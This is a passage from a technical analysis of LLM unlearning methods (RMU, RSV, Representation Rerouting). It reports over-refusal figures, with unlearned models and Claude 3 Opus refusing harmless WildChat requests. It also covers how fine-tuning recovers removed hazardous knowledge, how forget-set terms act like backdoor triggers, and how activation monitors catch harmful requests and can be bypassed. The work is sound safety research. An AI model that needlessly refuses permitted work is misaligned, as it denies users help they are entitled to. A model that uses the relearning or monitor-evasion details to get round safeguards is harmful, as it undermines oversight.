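A filtered model would also make the relearning results easier to interpret, because it would show how much a model can learn from the fine-tuning texts when it has no hidden knowledge to recover. Suppose the same fine-tuning raised an unlearned model to 50% on WMDP and a filtered model to 30%. The 20-point difference would roughly measure what unlearning had covered up. If both models reached 50%, the recovery would look like ordinary learning. For a fair comparison, someone would have to train two language models of the same size from scratch, on data that differed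 only in whether it included the hazardous texts.

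## What happens on harmless prompts

An unlearned model has to distinguish hazardous text from other text, and it sometimes does so incorrectly. RMU trains the same few layers on hazardous papers and on Wikipedia articles, so only the content of a prompt can determine whether its activations move. If a harmless prompt resembles the hazardous papers, its activations may therefore end up near the target vector. The user then tends to get a wrong or muddled answer if the target is a random vector, or a needless refusal if it is a refusal vector.

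In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) describe unlearning as a filter on harmful queries, because fine-tuning on general web text brought biology accuracy back to about its original level. If unlearning mostly adds a filter, that filter can let hazardous questions through and block harmless ones.

### Which subjects suffer

RMU's large losses in virology and computer security were not peculiar to Zephyr-7B. Li and colleagues report these scores before and after unlearning biology and cybersecurity:

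| | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1% → 63.2% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 50.0% → 49.0% | 65.0% → 45.0% |
| Yi-34B | 88.9% → 84.0% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 63.0% → 57.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6% → 81.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 64.0% → 67.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

Zephyr-7B lost nearly all of its margin over chance in virology and half of it in computer security, but only about a tenth in college biology. The older methods damaged a wider range of subjects. SSD, for example, lowered Zephyr-7B's college biology score to 46.5%. The larger Yi-34B was no more precise, losing 38 points in computer security.

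RMU was hardly more precise than CUT when Li and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on law fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%, losing three-quarters of its margin over chance. Accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell only from 58.6% to 54.5%.

Accuracy on related subjects fell less when physics or economics was removed. Removing physics lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%, and removing economics lowered its accuracy on econometrics from 45.6% to 41.2%. But the model was already barely above chance in mathematics, and the 5.4-point drop erased more than half of its margin over chance.

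### The part played by Wikitext

Using Wikitext as the retain set probably explains much of this pattern. The retain loss holds activations in place on general encyclopaedia articles, few of which resemble virology papers, so training does little to teach the model to distinguish introductory virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues acknowledge that with Wikitext, RMU "cannot determine exactly what knowledge to unlearn and retain". They accepted this because retain texts closer to the forget set seemed to reteach the hazardous knowledge.

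In one of their measurements, the model still seemed to distinguish harmless texts from hazardous ones well. They ran the unlearned Yi-34B on biology and computing texts that they had collected as retain sets but not used in training. The activation norms on these texts stayed close to those of the original model, unlike the norms on hazardous texts.

However, these texts leave out the difficult cases. Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude biology papers on WMDP question topics and found the computing texts by searching for terms such as "databases" and "web development". The measurement therefore covers general biology and general computing, which mostly survived in the table above, and gives little information about virology or computer security.

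### One virus name in a harmless question

An unlearned model can fail a question on an unrelated subject if the question contains a single term from the forget set. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a name that appears often in the biology forget set. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the virus might have been an acceptable answer. Although the correct option was unchanged, the accuracy of an RMU version of Zephyr-7B fell nearly to chance. A version of RMU with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances of its activations, did no better.

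In the paper that introduced RSV, Dang and colleagues repeated the test with more methods and models. The original Zephyr-7B scored 59.8% on the altered questions, slightly more than its 58.4% on the unaltered ones, presumably because a virus is easy to rule out as the answer to a question about anatomy. The unlearned models each scored nearly 57% on the unaltered questions, but on the altered ones they scored only 47.3% with RMU, 43.3% with Adaptive RMU and 48.8% with RSV. RSV's additive target thus protected the model only slightly better than RMU's absolute one.

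Methods that act on the model's outputs did worse, so random targets are not the main cause of this fragility. The six versions of NPO and DPO that Dang and colleagues tested lost an average of 43.3% of the original model's accuracy on the altered questions. By the same calculation, RMU lost about 21%.

RMU did much worse on other models. With the virus name, its accuracy fell from about 60% on the unaltered questions to 34.4% on Llama-3-8B, and from about 58% to 27.2% on Mistral-7B. The Mistral result is close to what Thaker and colleagues found on Zephyr-7B, so their disagreement with Dang and colleagues about that model may come from differences between training runs. The wording may also matter, since the sample prompt in the later paper has "SARS-CoV-19", which is not the name of a real virus and may be a weaker cue.

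The same two models also failed on real questions from neighbouring subjects. After RMU, Mistral-7B scored 25.0% on college biology, which is chance level, and Llama-3-8B scored 34.7%. The loss in college biology is therefore not always as mild as Li and colleagues found, and a model can lose a subject completely while its MMLU average barely changes.

A virus name in a single option can affect the whole answer because attention carries information from the name to the last token, which determines the answer. RMU also pushes the activations of every token in a hazardous text towards the target, even those of words such as "the". The model can learn to do this only by using the context, so the activations of ordinary words that follow a virus name may move towards the target too.

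### Forget tokens as backdoor triggers

Dang and colleagues compare this failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants examples in a model's training data so that a chosen trigger causes a chosen error. For example, an attacker might add a small yellow square to pictures of stop signs and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model then reads stop signs correctly unless they have a yellow square.

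In RMU, the forget set corresponds to the planted examples, its characteristic tokens to the trigger, and the target vector c·u to the false label. Nobody has to insert the trigger, because the hazardous papers already contain it. The retain set provides the clean examples, on which the model must behave normally. If training succeeds, the model produces its original activations on ordinary text and the target vector whenever the trigger appears, even in a harmless question. Dang and colleagues stress that the comparison does not imply any malicious new ability.

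If the comparison holds, tokens typical of the forget set should do more damage than others, and a further experiment by Dang and colleagues supports this. They took two-word phrases from the hazardous texts and used a separate language model to measure how close each phrase was in meaning to its source document. When the phrases replaced a wrong answer option, those closer in meaning to their source documents lowered accuracy more.

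Accuracy also fell more with longer phrases. Zephyr-7B with RMU scored 52.7% with two-word phrases, 48.3% with four words, 44.6% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. Some of this decline may be unrelated to unlearning, because a long, irrelevant option could distract any model, and the paper gives no scores for the original model on these versions.

General fragility does not seem to explain the effect. When Dang and colleagues attacked ordinary MMLU questions by misspelling words or substituting synonyms, the RMU model scored only 1.4 to 3.1 points below the original model under the same attacks, whereas a virus name lowered its score by 12.5 points.

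Their mathematical account fits the backdoor comparison less well. They model the effect of a forget token as a small random shift in the activation that averages zero, and derive that the output shifts randomly too. A backdoor should instead move the activation in one direction, towards the target. To support the zero-average assumption, they plot the shifts along their first two principal components and find them centred near zero. But computing principal components usually starts with subtracting the average, which would centre the plot on zero whatever the shifts were.

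### Adding noise to the retain set

If forgetting resembles planting a backdoor, the retain loss can act as the defence. Dang and colleagues strengthen it with Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), which adds a new random vector δ to the frozen model's activation on ordinary text at each training step. For RMU, the retain loss becomes

L_retain = average of ‖h_new − (h_old + δ)‖²

Each coordinate of δ comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ν. This noise is meant to make the model less sensitive to small disturbances around ordinary activations, so that a stray forget token does less harm. RNA needs no extra pass through the model and also works with output-based methods.

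The table shows accuracy without and with RNA. The last column gives the score on MMLU questions with a virus name among the options.

| | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with virus name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 28.2% → 29.8% | 56.8% → 56.9% | 47.3% → 52.3% |
| Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU | 28.6% → 30.0% | 56.7% → 56.4% | 43.3% → 56.6% |
| Zephyr-7B, RSV | 28.4% → 29.6% | 56.6% → 57.1% | 48.8% → 56.4% |
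| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 31.4% → 34.6% | 60.3% → 60.2% | 34.4% → 47.3% |
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 31.7% → 31.7% | 58.2% → 58.6% | 27.2% → 42.2% |

RNA recovered about 40% of the lost accuracy for RMU on Zephyr-7B and about 80% for Adaptive RMU. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, ordinary weight decay or dropout recovered about half as much as RNA. RNA also raised college biology accuracy from 34.7% to 60.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 25.0% to 38.1% on Mistral-7B.

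RNA did not improve accuracy with every trigger. With phrases of two to sixteen words, it lowered RMU's accuracy on Zephyr-7B by 0.4 to 1.8 points. But it raised Adaptive RMU's accuracy with two-word and four-word phrases, by more than five points each.

### Why the noise might help

Dang and colleagues derive the probability that a model trained with RNA "rejects" the effect of a forget token, meaning that the token does not raise the model's loss on the harmless question:

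P ≈ 1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(√(η/ν) / (1 + r))

Here η is the variance of the disturbance from the forget token, ν is the variance of the added noise, and r is the slope of the loss with the token present divided by its slope without it. If η = ν and r = 1, the probability is about 35%. Adding more noise raises the probability, but never above 50%.

This is a weak guarantee, and Dang and colleagues overstate it when they write that rejection happens with high probability. The derivation also assumes fresh noise in the activations whenever the model answers, whereas RNA adds noise only during training. Enough fresh noise would make the loss as likely to rise as to fall, which explains the 50% limit. The derivation also contains an algebra error. The factor 1 + r should be √(1 + r²), which lowers the probability in the example to about 30%.

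There may be another explanation for RMU. Like an additive target that changes at every step, noise with a mean of zero adds only a constant to the expected retain loss, so it does not change which weights minimize that expected loss. Its effect must come from the randomness of individual steps, which may be considerable. With 4,096 coordinates and ν = 0.03, the value used for RMU on Zephyr-7B, δ has a length of about 11, which is longer than the target vector.

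The noise may partly weaken the forgetting. Dang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that makes slower progress in a steady direction when the gradients fluctuate. The retain weight of 1,200 magnifies these fluctuations. The slight rise in most WMDP scores fits this explanation, as does their finding that RNA models relearned hazardous knowledge faster.

An experiment with news articles is also consistent with weaker forgetting. With a target vector of length 150, RMU made a Llama-2-7B model forget far too much. Its answers scored 13.7 for overlap with the correct answers on the forgotten articles and 18.0 on other articles. With the largest amount of RNA noise tested, the scores were 53.9 and 51.0, so RNA restored the unwanted knowledge along with the rest. Weaker forgetting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the WMDP score on Mistral-7B did not change.

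### Needless refusals after decoupling

Representation Rerouting makes similar mistakes on ordinary conversations, but apparently not many. Zou and colleagues took 500 harmless English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and counted how many each model refused.

| | Refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B with RR | 3.4% |
| Mistral-7B trained to resist GCG | 10.6% |
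| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 6.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.6% |

On Mistral-7B, RR raised the number of refusals from 10 to 17, which could be chance. On Llama-3-8B it raised the number from 11 to 31, which is less likely to be chance. For ordinary models, Zou and colleagues looked only for stock refusal phrases. For RR models, they also used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is and is usually high for gibberish, so the RR figures include broken answers as well as polite refusals.

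These rates look much better than RMU's results with a virus name, but the tests are too different to show that decoupling is more precise. Few everyday requests resemble the harmful training data, whereas every question in the virus test contains a forget token. RR's retain set also includes harmless requests that sound harmful, which RMU's retain set, Wikitext, lacks. RMU might make fewer mistakes with a retain set like RR's, although earlier attempts to use texts from the same field as the forget set weakened its forgetting. A fair comparison would train both methods with the same retain set, then test them on harmless questions that contain a virus name.

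### Broken output as a warning

Gibberish is a defect when the question is harmless, but it may be better than a fluent falsehood because the reader can see that something has gone wrong. Readers do not always get this warning when the target is random, since RMU models also write fluent falsehoods, and a wrong letter on a multiple-choice test looks like any other answer.

The activations can provide a more reliable signal than the text. In an RR model, the norms and cosines can change sharply before the model writes its first word. Zou and colleagues suggest detecting this change with a probe, then stopping the answer and telling the user that the system classified the request as harmful. Measuring the cosine requires the original model's activations, but measuring the norm does not. With RMU, the developer also knows the target vector and can check how far an activation points along it.

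Such a monitor would repeat the model's mistakes, because it detects the disruption rather than the hazard. A harmless question that mentions a virus could still trigger it, but the user would get a clear message instead of a wrong answer and could rephrase the question. The developer could collect these false alarms and add similar texts to the retain set. Methods that aim for a coherent refusal train the model itself to produce the message, while a monitor can provide one without a change to the target vector.

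If monitoring works well, a developer could leave the original model unchanged and stop it when its activations look harmful. Zou and colleagues compared RR with a classifier that does this. They adjusted the classifier to refuse about as many harmless requests as RR did, 3.6% on Mistral-7B and 6.2% on Llama-3-8B, so a more lenient setting does not explain why it stopped fewer attacks. An attacker who gets past a monitor on an RR model may still receive gibberish instead of the usable answer the original model would give.
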